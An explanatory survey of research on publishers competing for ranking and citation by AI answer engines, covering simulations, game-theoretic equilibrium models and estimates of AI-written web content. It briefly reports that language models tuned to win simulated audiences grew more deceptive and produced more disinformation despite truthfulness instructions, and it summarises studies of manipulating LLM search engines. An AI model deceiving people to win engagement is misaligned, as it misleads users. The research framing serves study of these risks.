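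Every five rounds, a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the pages from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. On a sample of 60 pages, its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human raters' scores. The three models come from different companies, which reduces the risk that a model favours its own writing. The researchers ran the experiment five times in each domain, with different random seeds.

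The simulation rewards rank, although publishers care about citations. To check whether higher-ranked pages are more likely to be cited, the researchers had the ranking model write answers with citations. A randomly chosen cited page outranked a randomly chosen uncited one 85.3% of the time (AUC 0.853), ranging from 73% in retail to 93% in news. But the same model did the ranking and the answering, so the check shows only that its rankings are consistent with its own citations. A live engine also has to retrieve the pages, and its citations may follow rank less closely.

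The main measure is the rank correlation between pages' closeness to the winning profile and their quality scores. It is 1 if ranking pages by closeness gives the same order as ranking them by quality, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Change | Change with random targets | Average quality, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
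| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | +0.001 | 3.51, 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | not run | 2.27, 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.018 | not run | 3.02, 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | not run | 2.91, 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | −0.036 | 2.20, 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | +0.014 | 3.03, 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, and about four-fifths of that average fall came in the first five rounds. Quality hardly changed in most domains. It rose in retail and fell noticeably only in books, where the correlation had been close to zero from the start. The pages did not become much more alike either, although CHASE stands for "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation". Average similarity changed by at most 0.014 in any domain, on a scale where identical pages score 1.

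Repeated rewriting might weaken the correlation regardless of the target, so the researchers reran three domains with random targets. The correlation fell much less or rose slightly. In debate, the random-target run started with a correlation of only 0.009, compared with 0.104 in the main run, so there was almost no association to lose. Retail and news are fairer comparisons, and they also suggest that the choice of target matters.

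### When a measure becomes a target

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975.

Suppose 20 of 100 pages about earbuds report real tests, and 16 of those 20 have a table of battery lives, as do 8 of the 80 pages without tests. An engine that favours tables does fairly well, because two-thirds of the pages with a table report a real test. Now half of the other 72 pages without tests add a table, perhaps copied from the manufacturers. That makes 44 such pages with a table, and only 27% of all pages with a table now report a real test. None of the pages has got worse, and some may be easier to read, but a table is now a much weaker sign of a real test. The correlation in *CHASE* can fall in this way while quality holds steady.

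The effect is small and uneven. The starting correlation averaged 0.12, so closeness to the winning profile accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in quality rankings, and the correlation had little room to fall. In news, it was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, so a simulation that stopped there would have shown a rise. The target profiles are also partly noise, because the weights of 25 features are estimated from only about 10 to 20 winning pages in each domain. When the researchers changed the cut-off for winning, the old and new sets of chosen features overlapped by about 40%, compared with 11% for random choices. The simulation compares quality with closeness to a profile rather than with rank, so it doesn't directly show that the top-ranked pages became worse relative to the others.

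The simulated creators don't plan ahead or respond to particular rivals, and the ranker never changes, so the result applies only to the faster loop, over a short horizon. Studying the slower loop requires games in which the engine defends itself, which are discussed later.

The finding that quality held up is also uncertain, because Claude Haiku judged accuracy from the text alone and could easily miss a plausible invention. A separate audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in 3.4% of them, but it compared each rewrite only with the previous version, so an invention that survived one round would count as original text in the next. If each rewrite had an independent 3.4% chance of adding an invention, about 19% of pages would have gained at least one after six rewrites.

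The risk may be higher when a publisher trains its writing model on what wins, which *CHASE* did not do with its rewriting model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. On simulated social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. The audiences simulated people rather than answer engines, but a publisher could train a model on citations in much the same way.

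### Copying the winner

The creators in *CHASE* receive a list of target features and never read the winning page. Real publishers can read it, and past rankings are often their only clue to a hidden ranking rule, so copying the winner is an obvious strategy. Students did this in early experiments where they revised short texts over several rounds to rank higher for a query. *Driving the Herd* (2021) proposes that a search engine's designers could exploit this habit by writing a page with the properties they want to encourage, ranking it first, and letting publishers imitate it.

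*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with small language models, using a simulator that later work calls LEMSS. In each game, four or five players run on the same model but have different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. They all start from the same short text, see one another's texts and past ranks, and revise for 30 rounds. The winning texts became more alike from round to round, and the players made smaller and smaller edits.

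Mordo and colleagues also compared these games with a seven-round student contest and found that the models copied more. On average, 3.8 of the four students' texts were distinct, compared with 3.75 and 3.6 in two sets of four-player model games. In five-player games between copies of Google's Gemma 2, the number of distinct texts fell to about 2.5, so an answer that cited all five would look better supported than it was.

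Instructing the players not to copy kept more of the texts distinct, but human raters found the texts slightly less relevant and slightly lower in quality. Copying apparently spreads good material as well as tricks. Three quite different ranking methods produced nearly the same pattern, whereas changing the players' model had a large effect. If this holds for larger models, how alike pages become may depend more on the models publishers write with than on how the engine ranks pages. Some companies, such as Google and OpenAI, supply both the models and the engines.

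Training a model to compete for rankings gives it an advantage, which shrinks as rivals imitate it. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) tested a publisher trained on simulated contests against untrained rivals that ran on other models. The trained publisher won 60% of the rounds, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Its lead had narrowed by round 30, as the rivals moved towards similar, highly relevant texts. The training also helped, though unevenly, under rankers that had not been used in it. A publisher trained on one ranker won half of its rounds under a second, but one trained on the second won only 28% under the first. A company might therefore train against an engine it can query cheaply and still gain something on the others.

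These contests probably exaggerate how similar real pages would become, because every player in a game starts from the same text and competes for one query. In the retail part of *CHASE*, each page describes a different product, so a seller can copy the winner's layout but not its content. Explanatory pages that answer a common question are closer to the contests. An engine could discourage copying by ranking for variety, but *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Kurland, 2026) shows that such rules often leave publishers with a reason to keep changing their pages.

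### When only some publishers adapt

Many publishers never think about answer engines, so in practice those that do optimise compete with pages that stay the same. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a related market in which an AI agent acts for the user. The agent reads short profiles that 100 websites provide about themselves, chooses a few sites, and answers from the documents they return. The simulation replays requests that AI search agents had sent to a real search service. Ten sites revise their profiles after each day's requests. The other 90 never do, and the documents on all 100 stay fixed.

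Over 60 days of requests, the ten adapting sites gained 48.6% more exposure in the answers. The agent's choice of sites got slightly worse for users, falling from 51.9 to 50.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The profiles barely changed in the last 20 days, so the market had settled into this state. The size of the loss is uncertain, because two further runs gave losses of about 0.4 and 1.2 points.

The harm came mainly from requests for which none of the ten adapting sites had a relevant document. The agent still selected some of them because of their profiles, displacing sites that had more to contribute. Academia.edu, for instance, added a line to its simulated profile recommending itself for queries on research and sustainability. The agent then chose it for a question about the history of golf tourism in Spain, although the site had repeatedly failed to supply a useful document for similar requests.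 The hobbyist who tests earbuds and never edits the page is in the same position as the 90 static sites.

Guo and colleagues studied profiles rather than pages, and a site's profile could claim to cover a subject the site had nothing on. An engine that reads the pages would catch some of these empty claims. But it can't check whether someone timed a battery, so a similar loss seems possible with pages too.

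### Why nobody stops

Publishers may keep trying to manipulate answer engines even if the gains shrink as others join in. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested the incentives on live engines in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, an early study of the subject. They set up pages for invented products, asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four, and varied how many of the pages tried to manipulate the engine. However many rivals were already doing so, the owner of an honest page could get more recommendations by joining them. But when all four pages did it, they all got fewer recommendations than if none had. One reason was that Claude 3 Opus, the model behind Perplexity in this test, often refused to recommend anything when several pages were manipulated.

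The questions included an instruction to search the researchers' own site, so the four pages had no outside competition. The engines are also from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. But the incentives form a prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't depend on a particular engine.

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out a version with two publishers who share a market worth 1. Manipulation costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. If only one publisher succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to $\beta$, because users trust the answers less. The expected payoffs are then

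$$\begin{aligned}
\text{both honest:}\quad & \tfrac12\\
\text{only you manipulate:}\quad & \tfrac12+\tfrac{p}{2}-c\\
\text{only your rival manipulates:}\quad & \tfrac12-\tfrac{p}{2}\\
\text{both manipulate:}\quad & \tfrac12-\tfrac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2}-c
\end{aligned}$$

With $p=0.6$, $c=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the payoffs to publishers A and B, in that order, are as follows.

| | B stays honest | B manipulates |
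|---|---|---|
| A stays honest | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.70 |
| A manipulates | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.31, 0.31 |

If B is honest, A gets 0.70 by manipulating and 0.50 by being honest. If B manipulates, A gets 0.31 by manipulating and 0.20 by being honest. The same holds for B, so both manipulate and each gets 0.31, less than the 0.50 each would get if both were honest.

Publishers can face the same prisoner's dilemma even when they are honest. If $\beta=1$, so that the market doesn't shrink, two publishers who both optimise each get $\tfrac12-c$, which is their old share minus the cost of the edits. Both would be better off if neither had optimised. But if the edits improve the pages, readers benefit, as customers do when shops compete on price. The dilemma therefore harms readers only when the winning edits mislead the engine or make its answers worse.

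Publishers also meet repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation might restrain them. Hu considers two publishers who stay honest until one manipulates, after which both manipulate forever. Let $\delta$ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Honesty then pays if

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.51. If a period is a month, most businesses would be well above it, since they value next month's income almost as much as this month's.

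The threshold can rise when manipulation becomes less reliable. If manipulation costs only 0.01 and $\beta$ is still 0.5, the threshold is 0.67 when manipulation works 90% of the time and 0.77 when it works 50% of the time. Two publishers with $\delta=0.7$ would stay honest in the first case but not in the second, because mutual manipulation would no longer damage the market enough to deter them. A partial defence could therefore make manipulation more common, whereas raising the cost of manipulation always helps in this model.

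Real publishers have less reason for restraint than those in this model. They can see rankings, citations and traffic, but have to guess whether a rival cheated. Hu points out that this uncertainty makes honesty harder to sustain. Newcomers may be a bigger problem. In the Chinese promotional network that Tang and colleagues mapped, many of the promotions came from new accounts. The owner of a new account has no record of honesty to protect and can abandon the account before anyone retaliates.

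## Does the competition settle into an equilibrium?

In Hu's game, each publisher had two options, and the game settled once both chose to manipulate. Real publishers can rewrite their pages in many more ways, so the rewriting may never end. It ends if they reach a pure Nash equilibrium, where no publisher can gain by changing only its own page. Whether such an equilibrium exists, and whether publishers reach it, depends largely on the attribution rule, the part of the selection rule that divides citations among publishers. Research on this question so far consists of proofs about simplified models and simulations of them.

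### Strategic authors in ranked search

Search engines have traditionally ranked pages by how likely they are to be relevant, a rule called the probability ranking principle. This serves users well if pages never change. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) asked what happens when authors choose what to write in response to the ranking.

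In Ben Basat and colleagues' simplest model, each publisher writes about one topic and only the top result counts. Suppose two-thirds of searches are about earbuds and one-third are about headphones. If two publishers both write about earbuds, each comes first in half of the earbud searches, or a third of all searches. A publisher who switched to headphones would also come first in a third of all searches, so neither gains by switching and this is an equilibrium. But people who search for headphones find nothing relevant, so the publishers satisfy only two-thirds of searches when they could satisfy all of them. Economists call the ratio between the best possible total and the total in the worst equilibrium the price of anarchy, and here it is 1.5. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that it never exceeds 1.5 in the two-publisher version of this model, and that with this split of searches no other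 ranking rule can lower it.

Relevance ranking does worse when publishers differ in skill. Suppose searches for the two topics are now equally common. A generalist can write an earbud page worth 0.51 to readers or a headphone page worth 0.50. A specialist can write an earbud page worth 0.50 but almost nothing useful about headphones. The generalist chooses earbuds and outranks the specialist, so nobody writes a good headphone page. Readers get a total of 0.51 instead of a possible 1.00. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily close to 2 when publishers differ in skill.

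They also found a partial remedy, which is for the engine to toss a coin whenever two pages on a topic are close in quality. The generalist would then expect only 0.255 from the earbud page and would write about headphones instead. The two publishers would no longer be competing, so the engine wouldn't need to toss the coin. For two publishers, this kind of rule keeps the price of anarchy at or below 1.683.

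Even if an equilibrium exists, publishers may never reach it. The usual test is better-response dynamics, in which one publisher at a time makes a change that raises its own payoff. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that, in its model, this process always reaches a pure equilibrium when pages are ranked by relevance, but can fail to under some other ranking methods.

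That result did not carry over to a more detailed description of a page. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, represent pages as points in an embedding space, so publishers can make changes as small as they like instead of picking from a list of topics. Each publisher also has an original page, which it would prefer to keep. The payoff of publisher $i$ is

$$u_i=r_i-\lambda\,d(x_i,x_i^0)$$

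Here $r_i$ is the publisher's chance of ranking first, $x_i$ is its current page and $x_i^0$ is its original page. The function $d$ is the squared distance between two points, scaled to be at most 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. In this model, the competition can lack an equilibrium when pages are ranked by relevance.

### Two publishers and a fixed target

Suppose pages lie on a line from 0 to 1, where 0 is a page entirely about battery life and 1 is one entirely about sound quality. Users want equal amounts of both, so the target is fixed at 0.5. Publisher A's original page is at 0.1 and publisher B's is at 0.9. Moving a page costs its publisher 4 times the square of the distance moved, in units where all the citations together are worth 1.

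Under a winner-takes-all rule, the page closest to the target gets every citation, and tied pages share them. At the start the pages tie, and each publisher gets 0.5. A can win every citation by moving to 0.11, for a payoff of almost 1. B replies by moving to 0.88, A moves to 0.13, and so on. Even moving all the way to 0.5 lowers a publisher's payoff by only 0.64, which is less than the 1 it gets for winning, so the publishers can keep moving closer in turn until both pages are at 0.5. They then tie again, and each publisher's payoff is 0.5 − 0.64, or −0.14.

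A now does better by restoring its original page, which earns no citations but incurs no penalty. B then has all the citations and no close rival, so it eases back to 0.89, still slightly nearer to the target than A's page. B's payoff rises from 0.36 to almost 1. Then A moves to 0.12 and the cycle restarts.

This game has no pure equilibrium. A sole winner that has moved can save a little by moving slightly back towards its original page, and one that hasn't moved is easy to overtake. If the pages tie short of the target, either publisher can win outright by moving slightly closer. If they tie at the target, both are losing money and either would rather withdraw.

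The cycle depends on the cost of rewriting. If moving a page cost 3 times the squared distance, two publishers at 0.5 would each have a payoff of 0.02, slightly more than the zero they could get by withdrawing, so both would stay. Language models make rewriting cheaper, so they could in principle end such a cycle. The two pages would then be identical, and the publishers would have spent nearly everything they gained.

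Madmon and colleagues propose a gentler rule, which gives publisher $i$ the share

$$r_i=\frac1n+m\left(\text{rivals' average distance from the target}-\text{own distance}\right)$$

The slope $m$ can't exceed $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of publishers, because some shares could then be negative. With two publishers and the largest slope, $\tfrac12$, A's payoff in the example is

$$u_A=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left[(x_B-0.5)^2-(x_A-0.5)^2\right]-4(x_A-0.1)^2$$

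B's page raises or lowers this payoff but doesn't change which $x_A$ is best. The best page satisfies $-(x_A-0.5)-8(x_A-0.1)=0$, so A settles at $1.3/9$, or about 0.144. By the same calculation, B settles at about 0.856. Each publisher moves once and then has no reason to move again, whatever the other does. Each ends with a payoff of 0.492, slightly less than the 0.5 it had before either moved.

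The linear rule is stable partly because it rewards moving so little. Both pages end 0.356 from what users want, compared with 0.4 at the start. The reward also shrinks as publishers join, because the largest allowed slope is $1/n$ for $n$ publishers. With 20 publishers and the same cost, A would move only from 0.1 to about 0.105. Madmon and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest the rule for niche subjects with few publishers.

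### Potential games

In most games, a publisher's best page depends on what its rivals have written. One can still prove that the process converges by finding a potential function, a single number $\Phi$ computed from all the pages. Whenever any publisher $i$ changes its page and the other pages stay the same, $\Phi$ must change by exactly as much as that publisher's payoff:

$$\Delta\Phi=\Delta u_i$$

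A game with such a function is a potential game. Any publisher's profitable edit raises $\Phi$, so publishers can never return to an earlier set of pages through profitable edits alone. If $\Phi$ can rise by at most 2 and publishers ignore gains below 0.01, they must stop after at most 200 edits. In the linear example, A's and B's moves each raise $\Phi$ by about 0.009, which brings it to its maximum.

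The softmax rule, which is common in machine learning, lies between winner-takes-all and an equal split. It gives publisher $i$ the share

$$r_i=\frac{e^{-\beta d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta d_j}}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance of page $i$ from the target. When $\beta$ is 0, every page gets the same share, and as $\beta$ grows the rule approaches winner-takes-all. In the two-publisher example, a $\beta$ of 20 gives an equilibrium at 0.322 and 0.678, much closer to what users want than under the linear rule. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 122, there is no pure equilibrium.

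Softmax does not produce a potential game, as an example with two publishers, A and B, shows. Every citation A gains is one B loses, so if a step by B makes A's next step worth more citations, a step by A makes B's next step worth fewer by the same amount. A potential function requires these two effects to be equal, which is possible only if both are zero. They are zero under the linear rule, where a step is worth the same wherever the rival stands, but not under softmax, where a step is worth most when the two pages are nearly level. Madmon and colleagues proved that a rule that divides citations in proportion to a score for each page always gives a potential game only if it gives every page the same share.

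A game without a potential function may still converge, but Madmon and colleagues found a softmax game with two publishers and a $\beta$ of 5 in which four profitable edits lead back to the starting pages.

### When the answer moves with the pages

In ranked search, the target is the user's question, which stays where it is. An answer engine cites pages that support its answer, and it writes the answer from those same pages. Dekel, Madmon, Tennenholtz and Kurland built this into the model in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*. Their engine picks the $k$ pages closest to the question and produces the answer

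$$y=\alpha\cdot\frac1k\sum_{j\in S_k}x_j+(1-\alpha)\,z$$

where $S_k$ is the set of those $k$ pages and $z$ stands for what the language model already believes. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the engine ignores the pages, to 1, where it relies on them entirely. A publisher's payoff is again its citation share minus the cost of leaving its original page, but the share now depends on the distance from $y$. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $z$ is exactly the question, this is the earlier model.

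A publisher can now get closer to the answer by moving its page towards the answer or by pulling the answer towards its page. With three pages and $\alpha=1$, moving one page by 0.3 moves the answer by 0.1. The publisher can make its page match the answer by placing it at the average of its rivals' pages, because the average of all the pages is then the same point.

Under winner-takes-all, this trick can go on forever. Suppose three publishers' original pages are all at 0.5, their current pages are at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and $\lambda$ is 1. The first publisher moves to 0.65, midway between the other two, and takes every citation. The second then does the same by moving to 0.675, and the third by moving to 0.6625. The pages close in on 0.667 and soon differ by less than any reader would notice, yet each move still raises the mover's payoff by more than 0.75, because a page with even the smallest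 lead gets every citation. Dekel and colleagues also proved that some winner-takes-all games have no pure equilibrium, both when the engine uses all the pages and when it uses only some of them.

The competition can cycle under softmax here too. In the next example, based on their proof, three publishers have original pages at 1, 0 and 0. The answer is the average of all three pages, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 20$.

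| Pages | Answer | Next move | Mover's payoff, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.133 | Publisher 1 returns to 1 | −0.21, 0.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 | Publisher 3 moves to 0.4 | 0.50, 0.82 |
| 1, 0, 0.4 | 0.467 | Publisher 1 moves to 0.4 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| 0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0.267 | Publisher 3 returns to 0 | 0.27, 0.43 |

The fourth move restores the pages in the first row. Publisher 3 benefits from leaving its original page only while publisher 1 is far away and pulling the answer upwards, which is temporary. Publisher 1's reason to return is also temporary, because it depends on publisher 3 being away from its original page.

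The linear rule is stable if the engine uses every page, so that $k=n$. Dekel and colleagues proved that the game then has the potential function

$$\Psi=-(1-\alpha)m\sum_i d(x_i,z)-\frac{\alpha m(n-2)}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,d(x_i,x_i^0)$$

Publishers who make profitable edits therefore move towards a compromise without intending to. The first term rewards pages for being close to the model's beliefs, the second for being close to one another, and the third for staying close to the originals. The proof works because any two publishers affect each other's incentives only through the distance between their pages, which is the same for both.

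The user's question affects $\Psi$ only through the model's beliefs about it. If $\alpha$ is 1, even that effect disappears, and the pages move towards one another whatever the user asked. With only two publishers and $\alpha=1$, the second term is zero as well. Two pages are always equally far from their average, so neither publisher gains by moving.

When the engine uses only some of the pages, the linear rule no longer guarantees that the competition settles. Suppose there are three pages, the engine uses the two closest to a question at 0.5, and rewriting costs almost nothing. The used pages are at 0.8 and 0.4, so the answer is 0.6, and the excluded page is at 0. The excluded publisher moves to 1, which is nearer to the answer. The linear rule also rewards a publisher when its rivals are far from the answer, so the publisher at 0.8 gains by moving to 0.2, which lowers the answer to 0.3.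 The publisher at 0.4 then gains by moving to 0.2 too, and the excluded publisher moves back to 0. The other two then raise the answer again, and after eight profitable moves all three pages are back where they began.

The excluded publisher gains by following the answer, and the other two gain by moving the answer away from it. Their incentives have opposite signs, so no potential function can represent them all. On the web $k$ is always smaller than $n$, since an engine reads perhaps a few dozen pages out of billions. Dekel and colleagues suggest that $k=n$ describes niche subjects with few publishers, or engines that rely on a fixed set of sources.

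### Stability and usefulness

A proof that cycles can happen doesn't show how common they are, so Dekel and colleagues ran 500 simulated games for each setting they tested, mostly with five publishers. They placed the question and the original pages at random. In each round, one publisher who could gain took the best available step from a preset list of directions and distances. A game counted as settled if, within 1,000 rounds, no publisher could gain more than a millionth of the total citations by any step on the list.

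When the engine used all five pages, every softmax and linear game settled, and softmax games settled in fewer rounds. Winner-takes-all games almost never settled. Giving the pages more weight in the answer made little difference. When the engine used fewer than five pages, softmax and linear games settled less often.

The near-total failure of winner-takes-all to settle may be partly due to the preset steps. Five identical pages at the point $z$ would be an equilibrium when $k=n$, provided that each publisher's penalty for moving there was no more than its fifth of the citations. Publishers who can move only by preset amounts will almost never reach this equilibrium, even where it exists, because they would have to land on exactly the same point. Madmon and colleagues used the same kind of simulation and acknowledge that publishers sometimes gave up because no available step would overtake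 the rival. Real edits are also coarse, so the simulations could be right about the outcome even if the step sizes contribute to it as much as the rule does.

The success of softmax is also less general than it looks. The main simulations used a $\beta$ of 1, and a further set tried values up to 2. Distances never exceed 1, so with $\beta=1$ no page can get more than about 2.7 times the share of another. In the tests by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT's model cited the pages its search ranked first at least 11 times as often as those ranked eleventh to twentieth. The chance of being cited isn't quite the same as a citation share, but a ratio of 11 between shares would need a $\beta$ of at least 2.4. Madmon and colleagues tested values of 5 and 10 and found that every game settled, but with only two publishers and a fixed target.

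Dekel and colleagues measured usefulness to readers by how close the answer was to the question and how close the cited pages were to the answer. The unstable winner-takes-all rule generally beat softmax and the linear rule on both measures when the engine used all five pages. Under that rule, the cited pages scored almost perfectly on closeness to the answer. Publishers did worst under it because they had to change their original pages so much.

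The exception was an engine that relied entirely on the five pages and not on the model's own beliefs. In that case, winner-takes-all gave less relevant answers than the other two rules. This may be because strong competition draws pages towards the model's beliefs, which in these simulations were centred on the question. Without those beliefs, publishers compete just as hard to match one another, which doesn't help the person asking. When such an engine used only one or two of the pages, winner-takes-all again gave the best answers.

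*The Search for Stability* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that instability harms users, but the two papers' results mostly agree when they compare similar rules. Under winner-takes-all, its simulated publishers repeatedly moved their pages close to the question and then abruptly away from it, so readers got excellent pages for a while and then poor ones. Even so, in both papers winner-takes-all served users better than softmax with a $\beta$ of 1. Madmon and colleagues found that softmax did better only at values such as 5 and 10, which reward closeness more strongly while still letting the pages settle. Nobody seems to have tested such values with a moving answer, and they might give an answer engine both stability and relevance.

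The competition can therefore settle without producing useful pages. Under the linear rule, the two earbud publishers settled on pages that barely addressed half of the question. Dekel and colleagues searched for the best combination of rule and $k$ under different priorities. Winner-takes-all worked best when publishers' costs mattered little, softmax when they mattered a lot, and the linear rule when the priorities were more balanced. Using more pages was better for publishers but worse for readers.

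All of these scores measure relevance, not truth, so a page with an invented battery figure would score perfectly if it matched exactly what users were looking for. Moving towards the target could be improvement, as when the hobbyist puts the test result at the top, or manipulation, as when someone makes up a result. If an engine can't tell the two apart, a rule that rewards moving towards the target strongly encourages both.

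### What the models assume

Publishers in these models know the attribution rule, the question and how the engine represents pages. In the work on diversified search results, Kurland defends this assumption as a way to separate the effect of the ranking rule from the effect of publishers' mistaken beliefs about it. Someone checking ChatGPT is in a very different situation, because it may retrieve different pages each time. A publisher who can't tell whether an edit worked may keep editing after the competition reaches an equilibrium, or stop well before it does. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether less-informed publishers would make the system more stable.

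How much a publisher needs to know depends on the rule. With a fixed target and the linear rule, it needs to know only the target and its own original page, because its best page doesn't depend on anyone else's. If the answer changes with the pages, the publisher needs to know more than this.

Convergence can also mean something weaker than every publisher reaching its best reply. In no-regret learning, publishers try different pages over time, and each eventually does about as well on average as it would have with the best single page in hindsight. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) proves that such learning converges under rules that divide exposure in proportion to a concave function of each page's relevance. The proof doesn't cover softmax, because its exponential function isn't concave.

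In the models, each publisher also usually has one page and competes over one question. A real page about earbuds competes over questions about price, comfort and battery life, and an engine may turn a single question into a dozen searches. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) found that when publishers compete over several queries at once, an equilibrium may not exist, even in settings where competition over a single query always has one. The guarantees for single questions are therefore hard to apply to whole websites.

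Averaging is perhaps the least realistic assumption. If one page gives a battery life of 5 hours 40 minutes and another gives 8 hours 40 minutes, a language model is unlikely to report 7 hours 10 minutes. It will probably give one figure or both. An average is more reasonable as a summary of which subjects the answer covers, and Dekel and colleagues point to older retrieval methods that successfully used averages of relevant documents. They chose averaging because a real language model is too complicated to analyse. But an average changes smoothly when a page does, whereas a real answer may switch from one source to another after a small edit. Such jumps prevent an equilibrium under winner-takes-all, so real engines may be less stable than the model suggests.

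Finally, the number of publishers is fixed in this analysis. The Chinese promotional network described earlier grew largely through new accounts, and a newcomer can disturb an equilibrium even when no existing publisher has a reason to change its behavior.

Some of these objections matter less if the equilibrium need not be pure. When publishers choose from a finite list of pages, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which they choose at random, each with suitable probabilities. Madmon and colleagues prefer pure equilibria because randomly chosen pages are hard for an engine's designers to predict and costly for publishers to produce. Users might also, by chance, fail to find a relevant page.

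### Publishers at rest, engines at rest

In a pure Nash equilibrium, publishers have stopped changing their pages under a fixed rule, while at a performatively stable point, the engine's rule no longer changes when it retrains. Either can occur without the other. For example, publishers may have settled under a rule that no longer fits their pages, and the next retraining would change the rule and disturb that equilibrium.

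*Performative Prediction* assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. The two earbud publishers violate this assumption under winner-takes-all, since their pages may be near 0.5 one week and near 0.1 and 0.9 the next, even if the rule hasn't changed. Under the linear rule, the assumption holds once they have settled, because there is only one equilibrium. A proof that publishers converge to a single equilibrium therefore justifies an assumption that the theory of retraining makes without proof.

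Even if publishers never settle, an engine can be stable in the weaker sense that it has almost nothing to gain by retraining. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that an engine can reach this state by choosing at random among the models it trained over time, provided its training method does nearly as well on average as the best single model in hindsight. The proof makes no assumption about how the data respond to the engine. In the earlier example of pages with laboratory figures, retraining moved the engine's estimate between 0 and 1 forever. If the engine instead chose at random between estimates of 0.49 and 0.51, its average squared error would be 0.260. No single estimate could get below 0.250 on the same data, so retraining could reduce the error by at most 0.010. Fakers would still arrive whenever the engine cited such pages and leave whenever it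 stopped.

When several engines compete, their choices also form a game. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a performatively stable equilibrium, where each company's model fits the data that all the models together produce, from a Nash equilibrium, where no company could do better by changing its model, even after accounting for its own effect on the data. The paper proves that ordinary retraining finds the stable kind under mild conditions, while efficient methods for finding the Nash kind need stronger ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity could therefore all stop changing while one of them would still gain by steering publishers differently. An engine may also deliberately change its rule to deter manipulation by publishers. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) analyses this as a repeated game.

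## What happens when answer engines read pages written by AI?

The loop can operate even if nobody is trying to influence an engine. Suppose a blogger asks ChatGPT for the best earbuds, has it expand the answer into an article, and publishes it. ChatGPT may retrieve that article when the next person asks, and so base its new answer partly on its earlier one. This could make answers less varied, less accurate, or both. If a company later trains a model on such pages, the model may also get worse, which researchers call model collapse. These problems have different causes, and any of them can occur without the others.

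### How much of the web do models write?

In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

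They used two detectors. One, from the company Pangram, learned to recognise AI writing from labelled examples. The other, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Both make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag has to be corrected. The simplest correction is

$$p=\frac{f-u}{s-u}$$

where $p$ is the true share of AI pages, $f$ is the share flagged, $u$ is the share of human pages wrongly flagged, and $s$ is the share of AI pages caught. Visokay and colleagues estimated $u$ from pages archived before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. The Pangram detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from that period. It caught about 72% of the AI text in one standard English test. If a detector with these error rates flagged 20% of pages, the true share would be about 23%. Their full statistical model lets the error rates vary with the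 language, length and type of page. It is weakest outside English, where the detector caught only 36% of AI text in the one available test.

The share of AI text was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was 30% on .com sites, 15% on .org sites, and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. On the sites with the fewest important links, such as those of small businesses and hobbyists, it was 27.5%, and on the most widely linked sites it was 11.6%. An engine that favours well-linked sites will therefore retrieve less AI text, except on obscure subjects that only small sites cover.

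*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and a Pangram detector, but found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages a month earlier. The researchers didn't correct for the detector's errors, but that explains little of the gap. Their detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before 2022, so they had probably set it to ignore lighter AI editing.

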